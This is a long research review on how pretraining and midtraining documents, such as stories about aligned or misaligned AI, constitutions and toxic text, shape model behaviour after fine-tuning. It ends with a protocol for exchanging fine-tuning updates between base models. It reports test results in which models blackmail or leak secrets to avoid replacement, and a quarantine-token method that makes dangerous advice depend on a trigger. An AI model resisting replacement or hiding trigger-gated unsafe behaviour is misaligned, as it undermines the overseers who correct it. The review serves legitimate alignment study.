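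The reversal itself is uncertain, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each corpus, and their error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. Scores were averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always chose the first would score 50 per cent. Position bias may therefore have raised the unfiltered model's score and exaggerated the reversal.

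Misaligned choices also fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining for the model trained with misaligned documents throughout, although the proportion of those documents stayed the same. This drop is unexplained. The reversal did not occur in the models that were given the documents late. After fine-tuning, those models still made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, but the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to between 6 and 9, depending on the prompt.

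### A difference that appears only after a later stage

Testing after one stage of fine-tuning can also miss an effect that appears in the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after about 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on 500 million more tokens each. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on safety text, made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. They trained each of the other four on differently filtered web text, discussions of norms, mathematics or synthetic educational material.

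After the same supervised fine-tuning, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability. The researchers then applied the same DPO, using ordinary preference data, and measured how many refusals of harmful requests each copy lost:

| Test of harmful requests | Loss after web text | Loss after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
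| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The safety text prevented an average loss of 8.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three fine-tuning seeds. The other four texts gave little or no protection. Lu and colleagues found a similar difference when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, although both copies learned the task equally well.

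The safety text therefore had a total effect on refusals that was close to zero after supervised fine-tuning and clearly positive after DPO. If a researcher treats the model after supervised fine-tuning as the base, an output-based split would count almost all of the positive effect as mediated by DPO. A weight-based split might not, because the same DPO update could do less damage to a model with a different internal representation of harm.

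The protection depended on the safety text coming last. It also almost disappeared when the same 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion. The models are small and the starting checkpoint is early, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about modern assistants. The experiment is more useful as a warning that models with equal scores after one training stage may behave differently after the next.

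### Reasoning training and less familiar tests

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning or test models on long tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) extends their work to both. The researchers took a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained copies on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned or misaligned documents. A third copy was not trained on these documents.

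All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. They were given no safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

As expected, the copy with aligned documents did best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, followed by the copy without documents and then the one with misaligned documents. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

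The order did not hold in more realistic conversations. The copies trained with aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. The aligned documents led to better results on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the misaligned documents did so on a test of concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, where the model takes a series of actions, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

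However, on every chat test, the copies trained on either set of documents were at least as aligned as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on text about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. If so, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI is a better baseline for isolating the effect of the AI's behavior than the copy trained on neither set.

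These results might seem to contradict those of Tice and colleagues, but the experiments had very different designs:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of synthetic text | about 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, late |
| Mixed with other text | yes | no |
| Later training | supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with safety examples | reasoning training with reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
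| Tests | multiple-choice questions | the same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |

Tice and colleagues' version with late documents is the closest match to OpenAI's design. On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the same order after fine-tuning in both experiments. OpenAI's disappointing results came from tests that Tice and colleagues did not run. In Tice and colleagues' personality tests, which were also further from the content of the documents, fine-tuning removed most of the differences between models.

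It is also unclear whether reasoning training removed an effect on chat and agentic behaviour or whether the documents never had one, because OpenAI reports no scores on the chat and agentic tests from before the reasoning training. The documents may only have taught the model about situations like those in the multiple-choice questions. Researchers could check this by giving the midtrained copies a small amount of instruction tuning, so that they can hold a conversation, and running the chat tests before any reinforcement learning.

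Other documents may have longer-lasting effects. Baines and colleagues describe the evidence on robustness as mixed. They cite work in which documents based on a constitution (a written statement of how the model should behave) improved results on new agentic tests even after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that adding the documents earlier might work better.

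### Whether further training brings the old behaviour back

An effect that fine-tuning hides may return if someone trains the model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The argument treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. If a little new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens by an amount inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

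$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{ft}}|\,\Delta_{\text{ft}}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the pretraining or fine-tuning dataset and $\Delta$ is the loss of fit. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning dataset, the model loses its fit to the fine-tuning data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches further under the same force.

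The derivation assumes a particular distribution of probabilities within each dataset and treats the model as if it compressed all the data at once, so the order of training has no role in the theory. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments above, where safety text protected refusals only if it came last, and misaligned documents had opposite effects after fine-tuning depending on when the model saw them.

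Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers, which suggests that fine-tuning is easier to undo than to continue. For Llama2-7B on one dataset, the losses were 0.159 going backwards and 0.202 going forwards, although some of the other gaps were tiny.

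In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive or safe examples had scores that fell faster at first and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial fall, which they interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

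But the second dataset explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, so some of the fall was ordinary learning. The experiment also did not compare models pretrained on different documents, so it can't show that an effect of particular documents returns when the effect of fine-tuning fades.

Tice and colleagues' models offer a more direct test. After the usual fine-tuning, they trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, which encouraged neither aligned nor misaligned behaviour. If the models were elastic in this setting, each should have moved back towards the rate of its own base model. Instead, they generally stayed at the level they had reached after fine-tuning, whatever their pretraining corpus.

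The two results are compatible if models lose their fine-tuned behaviour only when the new data counteract it. But then elasticity isn't needed to explain the loss. Tice and colleagues did find that harmful data could overwhelm the benefit of aligned documents. They fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and all four began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. None of the corpora gave consistently better protection than the others.

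### Crossing base models with instruction data

The experiments so far changed the corpus and kept the fine-tuning recipe fixed. Itzhak and colleagues varied both the base model and the instruction dataset. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, using three seeds per combination. To measure how strongly each factor shaped the models' 32 bias scores, they grouped the models by base model or by instruction dataset and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. This score is near 1 if models are much closer to their own group than to the other, and near 0 if the grouping makes no difference.

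| Grouping | Using one score per bias | Using scores for separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping the models by base model did at least as well as an algorithm that grouped them by their scores alone. But 0.104 is still a low score. With one score per bias, models with different base models were on average only about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base model.

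The more serious problem is that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment estimates the total effect of replacing the base model. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned. These two models are more alike, which makes architecture a less likely explanation, but they still differ in more than their training data. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining the same architecture on different corpora, which the researchers considered too expensive.

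Some effects of pretraining also seem to appear only after fine-tuning. One of the 32 scores measures whether a model judges arguments by how believable their conclusions are. The base models scored 0.04 (OLMo) and −0.03 (T5), neither significantly different from zero, while the original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most models kept the direction associated with their base model, so the base model influenced this bias even though it wasn't visible before fine-tuning.

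This helps to explain an apparently opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five model families multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer or examples with incorrect labels. An answer "flipped" if the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's wrong answer with it. In four of the families, the base model flipped less than 4 per cent as many answers as the fine-tuned version.

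AI2 released the intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, so Gupta and colleagues could see when this changed. Among questions the model could answer without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. By then, a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished flipped answers from unchanged ones predicted flips almost as well as the direction in the final model (0.755 against 0.759, where 0.5 is chance).

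They conclude that fine-tuning largely shapes this weakness, whereas Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Both can be right, because one comparison is about how a model changes during fine-tuning and the other is about why fine-tuned models differ from each other. For example, a fine-tuning recipe could make every model more sycophantic, with the size of the increase depending on the base model.

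Gupta and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so their result can't show how much any documents contributed. The rise from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent could have occurred even if the documents had no influence, or because fine-tuning activated something that the model could have learned only from them. The earlier example with three mechanisms had the same ambiguity. The stage-by-stage result comes from one model family, and the models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first.

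The fifth family, Qwen-2.5-7B, is an exception. Its base version flipped more answers than its fine-tuned version, about 5,580 compared with 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier fine-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may have learned assistant-like behavior from that data, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this. If so, fine-tuning the earlier models affected the later one through its pretraining data.

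### Editing documents and resuming training

Most of these experiments added hundreds of millions of tokens or replaced the entire base model. Testing a narrower idea, such as whether a machine's obedience in a story matters, requires a smaller change. *Rewriting History* gives a recipe for this in three steps:

1. Choose test questions on which a checkpoint shows the behaviour of interest.
2. Find documents related to those questions in the data that the model saw just before that checkpoint.
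3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the previous checkpoint with its optimiser state, and repeat the training with everything else in the same order.

The researchers applied the recipe to early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For facts such as the capital of France, they replaced documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", which made up 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the data in the interval. Accuracy on newly learned facts fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name prevented the learning completely, but required replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents.

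So the obvious documents were only part of the cause. Other documents may have taught the fact indirectly, or the model may have learned some of it earlier. A search for text about obedient machines could similarly miss many documents that affect shutdown answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers made a much finer edit by swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. The models' gender bias decreased. The same approach would suit the obedience stories, where a researcher could change only whether the machine obeys.

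The researchers repeated each run three to five times because training twice on the same data from the same checkpoint gave different results. They attribute this to small differences in how the computation runs across several GPUs. Even if two runs differed only by a small edit to the data, some of the difference in their results would therefore be noise, so a study of such an edit should include repeated runs on the original data.

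They tested only base checkpoints, a few hundred steps after each edit. To measure how much of the effect survives, a researcher would have to finish pretraining from both the original and edited checkpoints, then fine-tune both in the same way. Editing one of the last batches would take much less compute, since little pretraining would remain to repeat. It would probably also have a larger effect on the base model, as when Tice and colleagues added their documents late, but that effect might not survive fine-tuning as well.

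## When pretraining changes what fine-tuning teaches

Pretraining documents can have little visible effect on a base model and still change what it learns from fine-tuning. To test for this, researchers train copies of a model on different documents, fine-tune every copy on the same data, and look for differences that were small or absent before fine-tuning.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

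In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, or constitution, then fine-tuned them on conversations that comply with it.

In their simplest experiment, researchers wrote two specifications that favour the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but for different reasons. One cites affordability and the other cites American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American political positions. Copies trained on the documents and given general instruction tuning, but no cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly.

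Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and calculated the interaction, which is how much larger the documents' effect was with the cheese conversations than without them. In percentage points:

| Model | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

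Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, one is borderline and five can't be distinguished from zero. Each comes from a single training run. The effect seems real in some models but is inconsistent, and only Granite showed it clearly for both values.

An interaction can also be positive when the cheese conversations make a model less pro-American. Fine-tuning on them reduced pro-American answers from the OLMo copy with pro-America documents. The interaction is positive only because the same conversations lowered the score of the copy without documents by 9 points more. The documents reduced the loss of a pro-American attitude during fine-tuning without making the cheese conversations teach that attitude.

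### Accepting replacement

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to the shutdown example. In their agentic tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking company secrets. The specification explains why fear of termination can distort judgement. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary single-turn conversations that included written reasoning and followed the specification.

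| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Li, Wichers and colleagues report that neither stage alone came close to the combined result, but that could be true without any interaction. If the two effects added up in percentage points, the documents alone would leave misalignment at 25 per cent in Qwen2.5 and 47 per cent in Qwen3. If they added up in log-odds, the figures would be 11 and 35 per cent. Only documents-alone rates above these would show that the documents and the fine-tuning strengthened each other's effects.

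The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data the models needed. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a given level of misalignment. Qwen3 needed a tenth as many when the examples included reasoning. But as the number of examples rose towards 80,000, fine-tuning with reasoning brought Qwen3 close to zero misalignment even without the documents. This suggests that enough fine-tuning can teach the same lesson, although the test can't detect any remaining difference when Qwen3 scores near zero both with and without the documents.

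Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 with 2 per cent of the fine-tuning answers reversed so that they violated the specification. Misalignment rose from 6 to 31 per cent with the documents and from 44 to 65 per cent without them. The documents still reduced misalignment by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 before. When 20 per cent of the answers were reversed, misalignment in the model with documents reached 67 per cent, about the same as in the original model.

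### The ship dispatchers

In the dispatch experiment described earlier, Baines and colleagues also midtrained control copies on unrelated text instead of documents about the charter. They tested several models before and after training on the 8,192 task examples, in which the charter and profit favour the same crew.

In GLM-4.5-Air, the charter copy chose the charter's crew in 33 per cent of conflict cases before training on these examples and 90 per cent after. The control went from 16 to 37 per cent, so the documents' effect, measured as the gap between the two, grew from 17 to 53 percentage points. However, 57 per cent of the control's early answers were unreadable, compared with 26 per cent of the charter copy's, so part of the early gap comes from the charter copy giving more readable answers.

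One way to reduce this problem is to count only the answers that chose either the charter's crew or the most profitable one. The table gives the share of those answers that followed the charter, calculated from the researchers' results:

| Model | Documents | Before task examples | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | charter | 70% | 93% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | unrelated | 70% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | charter | 69% | 79% |
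| Gemma 3 27B | unrelated | 67% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | charter | 69% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | unrelated | 70% | 24% |

The charter and control copies began with almost the same preference in all three models. The examples then pushed the controls towards profit, even though the two rules never disagreed in any example. The charter documents prevented that shift in the smallest model and reversed it in the other two. The early figures for the controls are less certain, because the controls chose one of these two crews in only 10 to 30 per cent of cases at that stage.

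For GLM, nearly all of this effect would count as mediated under the output-based split, because the early log-odds are nearly equal. By contrast, only 39 per cent of answers from the copy trained on the profit documents followed the charter by the same measure before the task examples, and about half of those documents' final effect in log-odds was already present.

When 164 of the examples favoured profit instead, the GLM charter copy's rate fell to 13 per cent and the control's fell from 37 to 5 per cent. This is probably because profit now fitted all of the examples and the charter fitted only 8,028. The charter documents' effect shrank from 53 to 8 percentage points, though about a third of it remained when measured in log-odds. Increasing the documents from 190 million to a billion tokens raised the charter copy's final rate only from 13 to 17 per cent.

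The copy trained on the 164 examples scored about the same as before on a quiz about the rules, but it became more sensitive to price, choosing the charter's crew less often as that crew's price rose. In a separate test on charter-midtrained copies of Gemma 3 27B, a prompt that named the charter and told the model to follow it made no significant difference, but a prompt that listed all the rules did. The models had kept their knowledge of the charter but did not reliably use it to choose crews.

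Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could fill gaps in the fine-tuning data. Their fine-tuning examples explicitly favoured the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules. The charter and control copies both learned those five almost perfectly. On the two missing rules, the documents raised correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. The models were compared only after fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that the base models already applied.

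The documents had more effect when they included worked examples. With ambiguous fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 65 per cent of cases after the usual documents, but in 37 per cent after documents that described the rules without working through a case. The control's rate was 22 per cent. In another setting, the researchers midtrained models on documents about an invented programming language and fine-tuned them on four of its rules. The models' use of four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, declined during fine-tuning.

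### Unsafe advice in a quarantined mode

Documents can also limit where a model applies what it learns in fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems may behave unsafely in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, but behave normally elsewhere.

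After general conversation training, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 pieces of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode. In tests without the token, it gave dangerous advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. Before the dangerous-advice stage, the midtrained model's rates on the two sets of tests had been 0 and 2 per cent, so fine-tuning had almost no unsafe behaviour to preserve.

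The model had still learned to give dangerous advice. When the system prompt said in ordinary words, without the special token, that the model was in "quarantine mode", dangerous advice rose from 21 to 51 per cent, about the same as in the model without the documents. The documents seem to have changed when the model gave dangerous advice more than whether it learned to give it.

The documents' content explains only part of the drop in misalignment. The safety-related documents reduced misalignment by about 32 points on the advice questions and 20 on the broader tests, but documents in which the mode makes an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or makes no difference, also reduced it, by an average of about 9 and 13 points. The method was ineffective in a model with 30 billion parameters, gave mixed results in one with 550 billion, and worked less well with 1.8 billion tokens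 of documents than with 300 million.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

The reversal that Tice and colleagues found with misaligned documents has a precedent in research on toxic language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained small OLMo models on filtered web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. They kept the amount of filtered text constant and trained each version twice. The table gives toxicity scores on one test, where higher is worse:

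| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The forum text made the base model more toxic but made its toxicity easier to reduce. The benefit was small after supervised fine-tuning, large after DPO, and largest with steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. On both toxicity tests, the DPO benefit peaked at 10 to 15 per cent forum text and then declined.

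Li, Chen and colleagues propose that a model trained on few toxic examples stores toxicity in directions that overlap with other concepts, so any attempt to suppress it also disturbs those concepts. In a tiny artificial network, features became less entangled as their share of the training data grew. In the OLMo models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the corpus included 25 per cent forum text.

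The prompting result is the most relevant to mediation because a prompt doesn't change any weights. On the second toxicity test, the same one-sentence prompt cut the score from 46.1 to 24.8 for the model pretrained with forum text, but barely changed it for the model pretrained without it (31.2 to 31.0). Pretraining can therefore change how a model responds to the same intervention, even without a fine-tuning update. Steering is weaker evidence for this because the steering directions come from each model's own activity and may differ.

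OpenAI's researchers cite this study when discussing why documents about misaligned AI sometimes led to better behaviour. They suggest that the documents might make failures more salient, so the model learns good behaviour from fewer reinforcement-learning examples. That would be a mediated effect, but they did not test this hypothesis.

### Stories and reinforcement learning

If documents change what a model learns from its own attempts, their effect could grow during reinforcement learning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using documents about the constitution for its Claude models and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories did not target the test scenarios. A large set of documents with an emphasis on positive stories reduced a model's rate of blackmailing someone to avoid shutdown from 65 to 19 per cent.

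This is more encouraging for the obedience stories than Tice and colleagues' weak results with fiction. The Anthropic stories often narrate a character's reasoning and emotions. The researchers think this helps but are unsure whether it is necessary. Any set of stories about kind, ethical AI might work.

To test whether the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasts through reinforcement learning, researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and trained each with reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Two versions had the same supervised fine-tuning and differed only in whether they had first trained on the documents. The other two trained on both the documents and specially written conversations, so their results can't isolate the documents' effect.

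The improvement persisted, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it "interacts positively with RL". A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, states that the more aligned versions "maintained that lead over the run", which is a different finding. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is positive only if the lead grows. If one model starts and finishes 20 points ahead, the interaction is zero. A constant lead is good evidence that the improvement persisted, but no evidence that the documents made the model learn more from reinforcement learning.

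Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original blackmail also suggests a direct effect. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat, with few examples of the model using tools. They argue that in unfamiliar agentic situations the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about hostile machines. To support this, they show that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this is right, better stories work by changing the behaviour the model falls back on where fine-tuning taught it little.

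### Changed lesson or different reading

In several of these experiments, the documents and fine-tuning interact. As in the earlier example with three mechanisms, the documents may have changed the fine-tuning update itself or the effect of the same update on the model.

A toy model of the cheese experiment shows how each could happen. Suppose a model's liking for an item is $w\cdot\phi(\text{item})$, where $\phi$ lists the features the base model associates with the item, and $w$ is a vector of weights that starts at zero and changes only during fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 1, one step of training the model to like cream cheese, $x$, sets $w=\phi(x)$. Its liking for a new item $q$ is then $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(q)$.

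Let $\phi_0$ be the features without the documents and $\phi_1$ the features with them. The effects defined earlier become

$$\text{direct} = \phi_0(x)\cdot[\phi_1(q)-\phi_0(q)]$$

$$\text{mediated} = [\phi_1(x)-\phi_0(x)]\cdot\phi_0(q)$$

$$\text{interaction} = [\phi_1(x)-\phi_0(x)]\cdot[\phi_1(q)-\phi_0(q)].$$

If the documents change how the model represents the training examples, they change the update. If they change how it represents the test question, they change the way the model uses the update. Suppose there are two features, "cheese" and "affordable", and the new item is a bus ticket:

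| What the model learned only from the documents | Direct | Mediated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese is affordable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus tickets are affordable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the model likes bus tickets only after both the document training and the cheese training, so the experiment can't distinguish between the rows.

The first row seems the most natural reading of Li, Wichers and colleagues' experiment, because their documents tied cheese to a value and their tests used items from other domains. But the documents also described an assistant with that value. The cheese conversations may only have taught each copy to answer as the assistant in its documents. The same update would then produce thrift in the first copy and patriotism in the second. The dispatch results allow the same two readings.

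### Evidence that would favour each reading

The test that needs the least compute is to compare gradients before fine-tuning starts. A researcher could calculate the average gradient over the 8,192 ambiguous dispatch examples for both the charter and control base models. If the two gradients differ no more than those of two control models with different seeds, the updates probably start out alike. That would favour a direct effect, although the gradients could still diverge later in training. A clear difference would be consistent with mediation but wouldn't prove it, because the difference might have nothing to do with choosing crews.

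Faster learning is only weak evidence that pretraining changed what fine-tuning taught. The fortyfold reduction in fine-tuning data could mean that each example produced a more useful update, or that the same update was more effective in the midtrained model. The recovery of dangerous advice under a "quarantine mode" prompt shows that the model learned the behaviour and usually withheld it, but the condition for withholding it could be stored in either the base weights or the fine-tuning update.

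Another approach is to introduce the documents after fine-tuning, when they can no longer affect the update. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) took the weight change from training on the documents and added it to assistants that had already been fine-tuned. Any effect of the documents in the resulting models must be direct. Baines and colleagues' grafted Gemma models don't provide the same evidence for the dispatch task, because they learned the task after the graft.

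The most informative experiment would swap the updates that the GLM charter and control copies learned from the ambiguous dispatch examples. With its own update, the charter copy follows the charter in 90 per cent of cases, and the control copy does so in 37 per cent. If the charter base still reaches about 90 per cent with the control's update, the documents mainly changed how the model uses the update. If the control base reaches about 90 per cent with the charter copy's update, the documents changed the update itself. If both swapped combinations stay near 37 per cent, the higher rate requires both the charter base and the charter copy's update.

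The quarantine experiment would need a different control, because the model without documents doesn't have the new token in its vocabulary. A better control would be the model whose documents say the mode makes no difference. It has the same token and similar midtraining, but its documents don't link dangerous advice to the mode. If this control's fine-tuning update produced little dangerous advice in the safety-midtrained base when the token was absent, the documents would be limiting the effect of fine-tuning through the base weights.

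## Exchanging fine-tuning updates between base models

Retraining with and without the obedience stories gives two assistants. Separating direct from mediated effects also requires two grafts, each combining one assistant's base model with the other's fine-tuning update. No training run would produce these grafts, so if one behaves oddly, the cause may be a mismatch between its base model and its update.

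### A protocol for the exchange

1. Fix the fine-tuning recipe and the tests before training anything.
2. From one checkpoint and its optimiser state, midtrain base A on ordinary text mixed with the stories. Midtrain base B with the same seed and data order, but replace each story with one of equal length in which the same machines do unrelated work.
3. Midtrain base C on B's data with a different seed.
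4. Fine-tune all three bases with the same recipe and seed. If the recipe uses answers written by the model, each base writes its own.
5. Subtract each base from its assistant to get the updates $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$.
6. Build the three grafts in the table below. Test their general abilities, then measure their log-odds of consenting to shutdown.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with new seeds, and calculate the effects within each repetition before averaging.

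| Model | Stories in base weights | Stories behind the update | Difference from B + $u_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B + $u_B$ | no | no | none (reference) |
| A + $u_B$ | yes | no | direct effect |
| B + $u_A$ | no | yes | mediated effect |
| A + $u_A$ | yes | yes | total effect |
| B + $u_C$ | no | no (other seed) | effect of grafting itself |

The interaction is the total effect minus the direct and mediated effects.

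Base C serves as a control because a poor fit between a base and another base's update can look like an interaction. Suppose the stories have a direct effect of 2 and a mediated effect of 2 in log-odds, with no interaction, but adding one base's update to another base lowers the log-odds by 1. The researcher will then measure a direct effect of 1, a mediated effect of 1 and an interaction of 2. The total is still correct, because both ordinary assistants combine a base with its own update. The graft B + $u_C$ estimates the size of this error, although a different seed may separate two bases by more or less than the stories do. Comparing the distances between the bases' weights would show whether the control is fair.

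Mixing the stories with ordinary text also reduces a bias that narrow fine-tuning can leave in a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on narrow subjects such as false facts about baking. The average difference in their internal activity over the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed the subject. A graft could carry a similar bias into the assistant and affect its answers to every prompt. In the study's models, adding pretraining text to the narrow data mostly removed the bias.

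### When updates transfer

Researchers first exchanged updates to reduce the amount of training needed. In 2023, Ilharco and colleagues showed that "task vectors", the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs of the same model, could be added together. In 2024, Huang and colleagues combined a chat model with the weight change from further pretraining in a new language.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved fine-tuning updates between versions of a model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.4 on an instruction-following test. Adding the update from Llama 3.0 raised its score to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Llama 3.1's own instruction-tuned version.

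They expected this to work because they assumed that two versions fine-tuned on similar data would receive nearly the same update. If the updates were identical, however, there would be no mediated effect. A successful transfer shows that the update works on the other base model, but it may also mean that there was no mediated effect to measure. A real mediated effect would make a graft differ from the ordinary assistant, and this difference could be mistaken for a failed transfer. Tests of whether an update fits a base model should therefore use abilities that the documents are unlikely to affect.

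The same experiment shows why the fine-tuning recipe must stay fixed. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, Llama 3.0 Instruct scored 28.8 and Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 50.3. The newer base with the older update scored 29.9, and the older base with the newer update scored 44.7. Most of the improvement came with the update, but this doesn't show that the newer base made fine-tuning more effective, because the two updates came from separate product releases and the fine-tuning data may have changed.

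Lin and colleagues also ran a controlled version. They took five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, and tried every update on every other checkpoint. As of December 2026, this appears to be the only published experiment with both crossed models for a change in pretraining and a fixed fine-tuning dataset. They did not calculate direct and mediated effects, but these follow from their accuracies on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), in percentage points:

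| Earlier and later checkpoint | Earlier, own update | Later, own update | Later base, earlier update | Earlier base, later update | Direct | Mediated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 and 600,000 steps of pretraining | 45.1 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 19.0 | −18.5 | −26.1 | +50.2 |
| Before and after midtraining | 60.4 | 75.5 | 70.3 | 24.0 | +9.9 | −36.4 | +41.6 |
| Halfway through and after midtraining | 75.7 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 | +1.4 | −2.8 | +1.2 |

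In the top row, both grafts do far worse than either ordinary model. We would expect this if the fine-tuning updates were incompatible with the base models they were moved to, so the huge interaction is probably weak evidence about what the model learned from the extra pretraining.

The middle row is harder to interpret. The update learned after midtraining raised its own base from 65.5 to 75.5 but left the earlier base at about its original score of 24.4. Midtraining included mathematical material, so the model may have had less mathematics left to learn during fine-tuning, and the resulting update would lack the mathematics the earlier base needed. But the update could also have failed because it was incompatible with the earlier base. We can't distinguish these explanations without results on unrelated abilities or a control like base C.

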